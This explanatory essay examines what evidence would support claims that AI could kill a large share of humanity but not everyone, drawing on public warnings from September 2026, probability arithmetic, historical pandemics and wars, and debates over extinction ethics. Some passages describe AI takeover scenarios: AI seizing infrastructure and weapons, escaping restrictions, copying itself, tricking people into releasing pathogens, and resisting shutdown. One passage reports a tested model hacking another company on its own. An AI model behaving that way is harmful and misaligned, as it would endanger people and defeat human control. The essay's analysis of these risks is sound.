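# The Evidence Needed for Claims That AI Could Kill a Large Part of Humanity Without Ending It

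## What is being claimed, and by whom

Some researchers believe that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction. A different claim is that AI could cause a partial-population catastrophe, which would kill a large number or share of people, perhaps a million or half the world, but leave survivors. Evidence for one claim does not automatically support the other, yet people who argue about AI in public often switch between them without noticing. They did so a great deal in September 2026, when the subject reached a mass audience.

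### The statements of September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. In his posts on X, which Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger* reprinted almost in full, he accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, AI smarter than the most capable people. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade."

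Coxon gave no percentage. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, replied that Coxon was right that AI could kill all humans. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quoted his estimate of more than 10% within the next decade.

The BBC programme *Newsnight* then put that figure to Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the methods behind today's AI. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years*, he called a 10% chance "not an unreasonable estimate" and thought it very foolish to assume a risk as low as 1%. He also said that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. That remark deserves as much weight as the number, because Hinton was agreeing to a rough size for the risk without a calculation to support it.

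Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* reported that Coxon's post had more than 170 million views. Readers already had reason to be uneasy, because in July a model that OpenAI was testing had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, on its own, according to CBS News.

Coxon, Hubinger and Hinton all spoke of everyone dying. Others who spoke up that week named a lower toll, or a vaguer one. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted Samuel Marks, also of Anthropic, on "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", a phrase that leaves open what would count as similarly bad. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit arm on 9 September. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that if companies build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects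 humans to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die." Semafor nonetheless reported his words under a headline about extinction, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

Hinton's odds of 10% to 20% have been reported for two different outcomes. In an earlier interview that Fortune reported, he gave them as the odds that AI systems would take control away from people, and called this a wild guess. That outcome is an AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems (systems with goals their makers did not intend) seize effectively all power from humans. For example, a group of AI systems might run the data centres, factories and weapons, with nobody able to switch them off. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* gives the same 10% to 20% as Hinton's odds of human extinction. The two are interchangeable only if takeover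 always kills everyone. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt guesses that extinction would follow a takeover about a quarter of the time. On that guess, a 10% to 20% chance of takeover means a 2.5% to 5% chance of extinction by that route.

Similar errors appear in the rest of the coverage. The computer scientist Cal Newport changed "all humans" to billions in the headline *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, which would fit two billion deaths as well as eight. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *"AI教父"辛顿* (2026), credited the 10% estimate to Coxon instead of Hubinger. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* presented Hinton's 10%, Hubinger's figure, a 10% to 25% range from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and the near-certainty of the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as "different numbers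 on the same claim." All four share the broad claim that AI's present course is unsafe, but their forecasts are of different things, because Amodei's range is for civilizational catastrophe and Yudkowsky's near-certainty applies only if somebody builds superhuman AI. Part of the confusion comes from insiders' own shorthand, p(doom), the probability of doom. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some people use it to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society.

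### The scale of tolls

Scripps News, carrying a CNN report on the September warnings, puts the world's population at 8.3 billion. The death tolls in this debate compare with that number as follows.

| Deaths | Share of humanity | Times the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0000006% | |
| 1 million | 0.012% | 20,000 |
| 830 million | 10% | 830 |
| 4.15 billion | 50% | 5 |
| 8.3 billion | 100% | 2 |

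A million deaths would be a historic disaster, but they would amount to one person in every 8,300. Showing that AI could kill a million people is therefore far from showing that it could kill a tenth of humanity, or about 830 million. Words such as "catastrophe" and "mass death" can describe either, so a usable claim needs a death-toll threshold, the number or share of people who must die for an event to count.

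Even with a threshold, a claim can either include or exclude extinction. "AI will kill 10% of humanity or more by 2036" is an at-least claim, which is true if everybody dies. "AI will kill at least 10% of humanity by 2036, but not everyone" is a range claim, which is false if everybody dies. Hubinger's estimate implies an at-least claim at every lower threshold, because if the chance that everyone dies is above 10%, so is the chance that a million or more people die. It doesn't commit him to any claim about a disaster with survivors.

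### The five parts of a claim

Besides the toll, a claim about deaths from AI needs a time window, an attribution rule (what makes a death AI's doing), a condition if it depends on one, and a probability. Without these nobody can check it afterwards or compare it with another. None of the September statements includes an attribution rule. On the other four parts they compare like this:

| Speaker | Toll | Time window | Condition or feared cause | Probability |
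|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | Everyone | By the end of the decade | Self-improving superintelligence | None given |
| Hubinger | Everyone | Ten years | Superintelligence from self-improvement | More than 10% |
| Hinton | Everyone | About ten years | AI smarter than people | About 10% |
| Marks | Extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | Next few years | None given | None given |
| Christiano | Most people "could die" | One year; three years | Loss of control of superintelligence | 4%; 15% |

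Christiano's 4% and 15% are most naturally read as probabilities of losing control, the risk his statement is about. He gives no separate probability for the deaths that might follow.

A risk estimate for ten years cannot simply stand in for one for the next two or three. A 10% risk over a decade would be about 1% a year if it were spread evenly, but hardly anyone in this debate thinks it is. Christiano puts 4% on the first year, which leaves 11 points for the second and third together. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Coxon told interviewers that colleagues at Anthropic regard the next year or two as "crunch time". Hinton's window has shrunk from 30 to 50 years, to 10 to 20, and now to perhaps ten or fewer, according to 凤凰网.

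The attribution rule decides when a death counts as caused by AI. The choice of rule hardly matters if a superintelligence kills everyone, but it can determine the answer for smaller catastrophes. Suppose that an AI system in a country's missile-warning network mistakes a harmless signal for an attack. Officers believe the warning, the president orders a launch, and 200 million people die in the war that follows. If the rule counts only deaths that an AI system set out to cause, AI killed nobody. If it counts every death that would not have happened without the AI's error, AI killed 200 million people, unless the two countries would have fought that week anyway. Herbert Lin, a Stanford scholar who sits on the Science and Security Board of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, said in a story carried by Scripps News that AI amplifies some dangers, such as nuclear war, but the material risk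 remains with the weapons. Depending on the rule they use, two forecasters could agree about every event of the next ten years and still report very different probabilities of mass death "from AI".

Misuse by people raises the same problem. Researchers measure the AI system's contribution as uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the system than without it. If two novices in ten complete a laboratory exercise alone and five in ten complete it with a chatbot, the uplift is three more successes in ten. A terrorist who consults a chatbot but would have succeeded without it receives no uplift, and whether the deaths he causes count as deaths from AI again depends on the rule.

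Hubinger added, in a post that Hindustan Times also reprinted, that he thinks the risk from present models is low. He worries about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes the next AI systems more capable. Coxon made the same distinction on CNN. Current models, he said in remarks that International Business Times quoted, might at worst hack into something and do a lot of damage to infrastructure. So neither man's warning supports the claim that today's AI could kill a large part of humanity.

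Some claims are explicitly conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome assuming that something else happens first. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put one in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title doesn't cover whether or when anyone will build superhuman AI. A reader who gives 95% to the book's claim and a 20% chance to somebody building such a system within ten years should put the chance of extinction from a system built in that time at 0.95 × 0.20, or 19%. Hubinger's figure, as he worded it, is an unconditional forecast for the decade, so it already accounts for the chance that superintelligence doesn't arrive in that time.

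The last part, the probability, is only as good as the method used to reach it. Forecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. If a river has flooded in ten of the last hundred years, the base rate is one year in ten. Extinction has no such record. A forecaster's past performance can also help. Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so that when they give a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days, it rains on about seventy of them. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts on questions such as whether a government will fall by June. Surveys and forecasting tournaments have collected estimates of AI risk from superforecasters and AI experts. The September figures came from neither a base rate nor a tested record. Christiano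 describes his numbers as a way of stating subjective beliefs, with no model behind them that could produce precise estimates. They have some value because he knows the field well, but a reader cannot rework them as one could a base rate.

### The causes people propose

Four causes come up again and again: an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war, a failure of infrastructure, and an AI takeover.

In the first, AI helps somebody make a dangerous pathogen, or an AI system arranges it alone. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said in the Scripps News story that a much smarter system might trick a human into building and releasing a virus. Eric Xing, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, answered in the same story that design is only one step, and that everything after it is delicate and likely to fail. His objection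 applies to every death toll, but most strongly to the largest, which would require the attempt to go almost perfectly.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, an AFP report, that an out-of-control AI could persuade people to start a nuclear war, including by hacking into early-warning systems. Such a war would be attributable to AI even under the narrowest attribution rule, unlike the false alarm described above. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, points out in the Scripps News story that operators keep nuclear facilities cut off from the public internet. This is a good reply to the idea that an AI could seize the weapons, but a weaker one to the idea that it could mislead the people who control them.

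Infrastructure failure means a cyberattack or malfunction that stops the systems people depend on. Axios lists a massive attack of this kind among the things a rogue AI might attempt. People would die indirectly, as hospitals, water supplies or food deliveries stopped, and the number of deaths would depend heavily on how long repairs took.

An AI takeover differs from the other three because it describes who holds power, and an AI could use any of the three to take it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Huo (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns*, that once AI systems are smart enough and control enough data centres, factories and weapons, people cannot recover from losing control of them. Soares expects extinction to follow, and he told the reporters in the Scripps News story that he means literally everyone. In his account, even an AI that hated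 nobody would remake the world to run more computers, and people could not live in the result.

Russell's near-term forecast is more modest. He told AFP that existential fears do not concern current systems, and in the Prothom Alo report he said human misuse was the higher risk "in the next year or two". He gave the example of an AI-enabled terror attack that could kill fifty people or a great many more.

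## How the burden differs between mass death and extinction

Russell describes a terror attack that might kill fifty people, while Soares expects everyone to die. Between those two tolls, one kind of claim gets steadily harder to support as the number of deaths rises, but the other kind often does not.

### At-least claims and range claims

A claim that AI could kill at least 10% of humanity includes extinction, so it must be at least as probable as extinction. A forecaster who gives 4% to extinction and 3% to a toll of 10% or more has given inconsistent estimates, whatever the evidence.

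The probability that AI kills a large part of humanity without ending it can be lower than the probability that it causes extinction. It equals the probability that AI kills at least a large part of humanity, minus the probability of extinction.

| Outcome | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% die, extinction included | 6% | 6% |
| Everyone dies | 5% | 1% |
| At least 10% die, but not everyone | 1% | 5% |

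Ana and Ben give the at-least claim the same probability, but Ben gives the range claim five times the probability Ana does. To defend his estimate, he needs one argument for why the deaths would reach 10% of humanity and another for why they would then stop.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate the two disputes with a conditional probability. Applied to a 10% threshold, their rule becomes:

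P(everyone dies) = P(at least 10% die) × P(everyone dies, if at least 10% die)

Ana's second factor is 5/6, or about 83%, and Ben's is 1/6, or about 17%. Sienicki and Sienicki add another term because they also count permanent loss of human control, which could happen without mass death. For literal extinction, that term is zero. Nearly all the difference between the evidence needed for extinction and for mass death concerns the second factor.

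### The last survivors

People are spread across the world, and some depend on modern infrastructure much less than others. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that evidence of severe disruption, or even of billions of deaths, doesn't establish extinction. Anyone who predicts extinction must also explain why rescue, adaptation and survival would fail everywhere.

*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of research on possible causes, sets a similar test for extinction. A catastrophe would have to kill virtually all humans in every environment they inhabit and leave the rest unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. It would also have to overcome people's ability to learn about the threat and respond. One team of modellers ÓhÉigeartaigh cites estimates that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill over 5 billion people, mostly by famine after smoke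 blocks the sunlight. Another team expects much less smoke. Even 5 billion deaths would leave some 3 billion people alive, and ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. He knows of no credible work that gives a plausible route to extinction from a natural pandemic. Experts disagree more about engineered pathogens. Two biosecurity researchers he cites call extinction from them extremely unlikely, while the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance at 1 in 30 for the coming century.

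Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, call an event omnicidal if it kills all or almost all humans, so an omnicidal event need not cause extinction. If an event killed 99.9% of people, 8.3 million would survive, about the population of New York City. A scenario that ends there supports a claim of mass death without extinction and refutes a claim of extinction. Similarly, a forecast of extinction by 2036 is false if a few thousand people are alive in 2036, even if they can no longer have children and humanity may later die out.

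A hostile AI might look for the people it missed, which a virus doesn't do, so the difficulty of reaching the last survivors may be weaker evidence against extinction by AI. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that such an AI would have a motive, because killing people would be much easier than watching them closely enough to stop them from building a rival superintelligence. Many people nevertheless think the difficulty of reaching the last survivors rules out extinction by AI. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* quotes a participant in a forecasting tournament who thought this was perhaps the most common argument there against it.

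I find no gap in that as a motive to hunt down the last villagers, but the argument also requires that the AI be able to find and reach them. RAND, an American research organisation, built its extinction study around whether an AI could do this. A claim that AI could kill a million people does not require that ability.

### Precedents

Mass death has happened many times. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed between 17 million and 100 million people, or 1% to 5% of humanity, according to estimates collected by ÓhÉigeartaigh. A forecaster can count such pandemics, work out a base rate, and then argue about how much AI raises it.

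For extinction, the nearest substitute is humanity's record of survival. From that record, one group of researchers calculated that natural threats, such as asteroids and volcanoes, have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending the species in any given year. This upper bound doesn't apply to AI, which didn't exist for nearly all of that time.

Some researchers fill the gap with analogies. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas-Groff (2023) used cases that people have compared with superhuman AI, such as the effects of human intelligence and of corporations, to set priors, which are starting probabilities before considering more specific evidence. His priors for extinction caused by artificial general intelligence by 2070 run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. They counter the claim that an unprecedented event must have a probability near zero. But the highest is more than 1,600 times the lowest, so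 the estimate depends heavily on the choice of analogy. His priors for such AI taking control of the resources that humans now control are much closer together, from 5% to 60%.

Larger death tolls also have fewer precedents. Even on the highest estimate, the 1918 pandemic killed 5% of humanity, half of the 10% threshold, and no recorded event has killed half of humanity. Past disasters have killed a million people, so a claim that AI could do the same mainly needs new evidence about AI's role. A claim that AI could kill four billion people has almost as little historical precedent as Soares's claim.

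### Tests and warnings

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) start from the premise that people should not run the experiment that would settle whether AI can cause extinction unless they are already confident that it cannot. They add that even indirect evidence usually requires somebody to build powerful AI, which raises the risk if there is one.

Waiting doesn't help much either, because nobody would be left to learn from an extinction, and survival may barely change a reader's estimate of the risk. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the true risk of extinction over the next decade is 10% or 0.1%. The chance of surviving the decade is 90% in the first case and 99.9% in the second. If humanity survives, her confidence in the 10% figure should fall only from 50% to about 47%.

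A disaster that kills only part of humanity leaves survivors who can investigate it. If a terrorist used a chatbot to start an outbreak that killed 10,000 people, police could recover the conversations, scientists could work out how much the chatbot helped, and companies could block that kind of help. Forecasters could check their predictions against what happened. Such an event would be strong evidence about larger outbreaks, because most of the steps are the same.

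A lack of small AI takeover attempts is much less reassuring than a lack of small disease outbreaks, because a misaligned system that could plan well would have a reason to avoid small, failed attempts that put people on guard. Researchers can still test parts of the takeover scenario, such as whether an AI system resists being shut down in an experiment. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a series of steps from mechanisms that researchers have observed, to plausible extrapolations, to extinction. Each step needs further assumptions, and the experiments support only the observed mechanisms.

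### How much worse extinction would be

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British moral philosopher Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He supposed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war, but he believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

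Parfit argued that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war. This depends on counting the future as well as people now alive. At today's population, the 99% war would kill about 8.2 billion people, and extinction would kill another 83 million. But Parfit wrote that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and that civilization began only a few thousand years ago, so extinction would wipe out nearly all the history that might have been. He noted that people with very different values could accept this argument. Classical utilitarians would mourn the lost happiness, while others would mourn the lost art, science and moral progress.

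Later writers, including Ord in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, made this central to the case for preventing extinction. In 2013 the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated the value of reducing the risk. He imagined a billion people living on Earth at any time for a billion years, which comes to 10<sup>16</sup> lives of a hundred years each. Cutting the chance of extinction by one-millionth of one percentage point, or 10<sup>-8</sup>, would then be worth 10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>-8</sup>, or a hundred million lives.

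Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts for argument's sake that future lives count fully, but disputes Bostrom's arithmetic. Bostrom assumes that humanity, if saved today, will survive for ten million centuries. For even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century must be no more than about two in a million. Yet many people who make this argument put the risk this century at 15% to 20%.

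If humanity faces a 20% chance of extinction every century, it has an 80% chance of getting through the first, 64% of getting through the second, and so on. These chances add up to four expected centuries. With Bostrom's billion lives per century, the expected future shrinks from 10<sup>16</sup> lives to 4 billion. Parfit's ranking then reverses, because going from 99% killed to 100% would take fewer lives than the 8.2 billion already lost. With ten billion lives per century, that last step would take about 40 billion, and his ranking holds. Both calculations assume that the few survivors of a 99% war would rebuild the population quickly.

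Defenders of the long-term argument reply that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. If so, the argument can again count on most of the enormous future. Thorstad mostly sets this possibility aside in the paper. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* cites an estimate of 10<sup>52</sup> future people, a number so large that it would outweigh everything else even if a reader gave it only a minute probability. Philosophers disagree about whether minute probabilities should decide such questions.

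Thorstad's last objection is that Bostrom's figures assume people fill the available space, whereas fertility is falling in most of the world. Thorstad reports one projection in which at most 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even if nothing kills us.

The weak point in the comparison is the assumption that survivors rebuild. Alexandrie and Maya Eden tested it by comparing the share of future lives lost in a disaster with the share of present lives lost. For extinction, both are 100%. If a disaster kills 10% of people now and the population later recovers, only 2% of future lives might be lost, so extinction is worse out of proportion to its immediate toll. If the population stays 10% smaller for good, 10% of future lives are lost too, and extinction is worse only in proportion to its immediate toll. Of the three standard population models they examined, only one clearly predicts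 recovery after an event that kills people but leaves buildings and machines standing, as a pandemic does. None predicts recovery after an event that destroys people, machines and natural resources in equal proportion.

Other critics reject the premise that people who will never exist can lose anything. On that view, extinction is still terrible because it means billions of premature deaths, as *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* points out, but it is only slightly worse than the death of 99% of people. Antinatalists go further. In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, Roberts (2025) describes their position as the view that a future without humans would be better than one in which happy people go on living.

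None of this makes extinction more or less likely. The stakes affect the burden of action, because the worse an outcome is, the lower the probability needed to justify a given precaution. They don't change the burden of belief. Someone who finds Parfit convincing has a strong reason to look for evidence of extinction risk, but still needs that evidence to conclude that the risk exists.

### Models too simple to contain extinction

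Kovarik and colleagues examine the hypothesis that virtually any goal we specify, pursued with unlimited power, ends in human extinction. This is an extreme version of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, a school that pays teachers by exam results may raise those results while the education gets worse. Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether the hypothesis is true, but they suspect that the usual methods of computer science would miss the danger even if it were real.

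They examine the following argument. People cannot perfectly specify what they value. An AI with a slightly wrong goal has reasons to take apart its surroundings for resources, and humans depend on those surroundings. Restrictions won't hold a powerful enough AI, because it can persuade people to act for it, copy itself, disable the barriers, or do something its designers never thought of.

To show what a model must contain to test such an argument, they imagine an engineer whose friend says that her rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A model with a stationary Moon cannot test this claim, however good its physics. Likewise, a model that tests the extinction argument must include an outcome that represents extinction. It cannot treat "human" and "harm" as simple labels, because the argument starts from the difficulty of defining them. The AI in the model must be able to dismantle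 almost anything and must have at least one realistic way around its restrictions. Most of the toy worlds that AI researchers use clearly fail these requirements. A boat-racing game, for example, has no outcome that represents human extinction.

Each added feature makes a model harder to solve, so researchers can prove what the best strategy is in a small artificial problem but not in anything resembling the real world. Models simple enough for proofs may therefore leave out what would make extinction possible.

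If researchers would lack a proof whether or not the risk is real, the lack of one is not evidence of safety or of danger. This answers people who say that somebody would have proved a real risk by now. Kovarik and colleagues don't treat the lack of proof as evidence of danger. They assume an arbitrarily powerful AI, which may be impossible to build, and allow that researchers could learn something by studying parts of the problem separately.

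In the online discussion of *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik explained that he had not defined the outcome as the death of "more than a billion people" because that would include accidents after which humans still control the future. He also thought that his ideas didn't depend on this choice. He seems to be right about takeovers. A model in which a takeover kills half of humanity must still contain an AI that can remake its environment and escape its restrictions, so it is just as hard to solve as one in which everyone dies.

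Most of this difficulty disappears for misuse and war, because a terrorist with a chatbot is not an all-powerful optimizer. Epidemiologists can check their models against past outbreaks, and experimenters can measure uplift in a laboratory. Their answers may be rough, but they concern the actual threat. Harm from AI's effects on society as a whole is harder to study, because Kovarik and colleagues expect formal study of extinction by that route to be extremely difficult too.

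### When the smaller toll is harder to defend

A claim that AI could kill at least a given share of humanity is by definition easier to support than a claim that it could cause extinction, because extinction would also satisfy it. For a claim that AI could kill a large share of humanity but not everyone, whether it is easier to support depends on the cause of the catastrophe.

When the cause is AI misuse or war, a claim of extinction usually needs more evidence than a claim of mass death. These causes tend to weaken as they spread. People isolate themselves from an epidemic, for example, and armies run out of missiles or targets. Some people should therefore be expected to survive, and anyone who predicts otherwise has to explain why.

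A hostile superintelligence may reverse this. If it can kill half of humanity against determined resistance, it can probably kill the other half, and if people can stop it, they may well do so early. For roughly this reason, Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. Greenblatt, in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, thinks that a large fraction of people would die but that extinction is unlikely.

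On Levin's general view, evidence that an AI takeover is more likely can make mass death with survivors less likely. Suppose a forecaster who shares that view thinks a takeover would kill everyone in 90% of cases, fewer than 10% of people in 9%, and some number in between in the remaining 1%. If no takeover happens, she sees a 2% chance that a war or pandemic involving AI kills at least 10% of humanity and leaves survivors. If she then raises her estimate of the chance of takeover from 5% to 50%, her probability of extinction from takeover rises from 4.5% to 45%, while her probability that AI kills at least 10% of humanity and leaves survivors falls from 1.95% to 1.5%.

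| Chance of takeover | At least 10% die | Everyone dies | At least 10% die, but not everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.45% | 4.5% | 1.95% |
| 50% | 46.5% | 45% | 1.5% |

The evidence that made her at-least claim seven times as probable has also made her range claim, which requires survivors, less probable. To claim that a takeover would kill half of humanity, she would have to explain why an AI that had killed four billion people would spare the other four billion, or how they would stop it.

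## The record so far: past mass deaths and deaths involving AI

Forecasters can use past wars and epidemics to measure how often disasters of a given size happen. To apply that record to AI, they also have to give a reason to think that disasters involving AI would resemble past ones.

### Four disasters as shares of humanity

Forecasters often use a threshold of 10% of humanity dead within five years. Of the four disasters below, only the Black Death comes near it.

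| Disaster | Years | Share of humanity killed | Same share of people alive today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death | 1346–1353 | About 10% (range 5% to 15%) | 830 million |
| Influenza | 1918–1920 | 0.9% to 5.3% | 75 million to 440 million |
| Second World War | 1939–1945 | About 3% | 250 million |
| COVID-19 | 2020–2023 | About 0.34% | 28 million |

The figure for the Black Death is a reconstruction. Fabiano (2023), in *What was the deadliest natural catastrophe*, starts from the common estimate that a third of Europeans died, or 5.5% of the people then alive. Assuming an equal death rate in the Middle East and North Africa adds 1.5%, and assuming half that rate in China adds 3%. Hardly any Asian records survive, so the estimate for China is close to guesswork. Our World in Data's *What were the death tolls from pandemics in history?* (2023) relies on newer histories that put the European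 toll at 50% to 60%. With that figure, Fabiano's method gives about 13% to 14% of humanity. If the deaths had been spread evenly over the eight years, any five years would account for 6% to 9% of humanity. The share who died in the worst five years is probably higher, because the plague peaked in Europe within about three years.

Even the highest estimate of deaths from the 1918 influenza falls well short of a large part of humanity. Fabiano puts the true share near the low end of the estimates, because any toll above 25 million requires implausible assumptions, such as that children had the highest death rates.

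The Second World War killed 16.6 million people in battle. Including civilians, historians usually put the toll at 70 to 85 million, out of a world population of about 2.3 billion. COVID-19 had caused about 27 million excess deaths by November 2023, according to the estimate Our World in Data prefers.

Some slower disasters killed about 10% of humanity. Genghis Khan's conquests killed 40 million people, or 10.2% of humanity, over 21 years, according to Economic Principles' *Large drivers of life expectancy through time*, from the investor Ray Dalio's website. In the century after Columbus reached the Americas, disease, war and slavery reduced the native population from about 54 million to 5.6 million, a loss of roughly a tenth of humanity. This is the best-documented case of a population losing nine-tenths of its people after a more powerful group arrived, and millions still survived.

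### Counting events to get a base rate

Samotsvety, a forecasting group, estimated a base rate for natural pandemics that kill more than a million people in a single year. It counted four in the previous hundred years: the influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968, HIV/AIDS and COVID-19. At that rate of 4% a year, the chance of ten years in a row without a new one is 0.96<sup>10</sup>, or 66.5%, so the chance of at least one in a decade is 33.5%.

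The group's final forecast was 22%. Its members thought better treatments and the lessons of COVID-19 lowered the risk, while bird flu and public resistance to new restrictions raised it. Their individual forecasts ranged from 10% to 30%, so the answer depended a good deal on judgment even though they started from a fairly clean count.

The 1918 influenza fell just outside the hundred-year window. Extending the window to include it would raise the chance per decade to about 38%.

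For rarer events, the estimate depends more on the method than on the count of past events. In 1859 a solar storm known as the Carrington event struck the Earth, and none as strong has hit since. Samotsvety compared several ways of estimating the chance of another within ten years. Fitting a curve to recent storms gives 0.7%. Assuming even odds of a repeat within the next 165 years, because 165 have passed since the last one, gives 4.1%. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary year with such a storm and one without to the record, gives 11.3%. The highest estimate is sixteen times the lowest.

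The death of a tenth of humanity within five years has at most one precedent, so any estimate of its rate depends heavily on the period chosen. Counting the Black Death as one such event gives about 1.5% per decade over the 680 years since it began, but 0.5% per decade over the last 2,000 years.

The count is more useful for a threshold of a million deaths, because it gives a starting point that AI might change. Suppose AI doubled the yearly chance of such a pandemic from 4% to 8% by helping people make pathogens. The chance over a decade would rise from 34% to 57%, and AI would account for the extra 23 points. The 4% comes from the historical count, but the doubling would have to be supported by evidence about what AI lets people do. Samotsvety's 10% estimate for a million deaths from AI, on the same list of risks, is not based on a count of this kind.

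### Extrapolating from common events to rare ones

When a death toll has been reached once or never, statisticians can fit a curve to smaller events and extend it. The death tolls of wars and epidemics both seem to follow a power law, in which the chance that an event kills at least x people is proportional to x<sup>−k</sup>, for some constant k. If k is 0.5, about 32% of the events that reach any given toll, whether ten thousand deaths or ten million, also reach ten times that toll, and 10% reach a hundred times that toll.

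Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, argues that war deaths, unlike most familiar quantities, follow a power law. To illustrate, he imagines that American heights did too, with the real average of 1.7 metres. About 180 million Americans would be 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone who measured a few hundred people would have no idea that the giant existed, and a limited record of wars could likewise give no hint of the largest possible one.

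*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) analyzes 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. It leaves out later ones because vaccines and modern treatments changed how they ended. The paper defines an epidemic's intensity as the share of humanity it killed per year. More intense epidemics are rarer, but their frequency falls off slowly, following a power law with an exponent of about 0.71. The 1918 influenza killed 0.57% of humanity per year. The paper estimates that an epidemic at least that intense now occurs once in 400 years on average, compared with once in 91 years around 1918, because fewer new epidemics begin today. If the rate of new diseases tripled, the average would fall to once in 127 years.

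Extending the curve from Marani and colleagues implies that an epidemic that killed 10% of humanity in one year would occur about once in 3,000 years, a 0.3% chance per decade. In a conference summary of the work, they estimate that pandemics that kill most of humanity would occur less than 12,000 years apart, assuming a vaccine or treatment takes a year to arrive. Both estimates go far beyond their data, since even an epidemic that killed 10% of humanity in a year would be 17 times as intense as the 1918 influenza, the worst in their record.

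Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 72 epidemics since 429 BC. The median epidemic killed 76,000 people, but the average was 4.9 million because a few epidemics caused most of the deaths. The curve they fitted to the tolls makes enormous ones so likely that its average is infinite, which is impossible because a disease cannot kill more people than there are. They therefore rescaled the data so that no toll could exceed the world's population. With this limit, the average toll among epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people was 20.1 million, compared with 13.9 million in the historical record. They argue that past averages understate the danger because the worst possible epidemic probably hasn't happened yet.

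Clauset analysed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He found the larger ones fit a power law, and new wars began at a steady rate of about one every two years. At that rate, the chance of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War is 43% per century.

| Study | Events | k | Share of events at a given size that reach ten times that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marani and colleagues | 395 epidemics | 0.71 | 20% |
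| Cirillo and Taleb | 72 epidemics | 0.62 | 24% |
| Clauset | 95 wars | 0.53 | 30% |

These figures are a good reason to reject the view that a disaster larger than all past ones must have a negligible probability. They are a poor guide to how probable it is, partly because other curves fit the same events. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) fitted Cirillo and Taleb's epidemics with a log-normal curve, which falls faster for the largest events. This curve matched the data about as well as a power law and gave the worst epidemics a lower probability. For wars, *How bad could a war get* reviewed seven studies that fitted power laws to battle deaths and found that only two had tested other curves, which also fitted well in both cases. More careful analysis of the existing data won't show which curve is right, because the curves differ most at sizes that no war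 or epidemic has reached.

The largest historical tolls are also among the least certain. Cirillo and Taleb use 137.5 million deaths for the Black Death, about 35% of humanity at the time, while Fabiano's best estimate is 10%. For the 1918 influenza they use 58.5 million, more than three times the low estimate of about 17 million. Their result held when they changed every toll at random by up to 20%, but historians disagree about these two epidemics by far more than that. Cirillo and Taleb say their conclusions also hold for their lower estimates, though their lower estimate for the Black Death is still 75 million.

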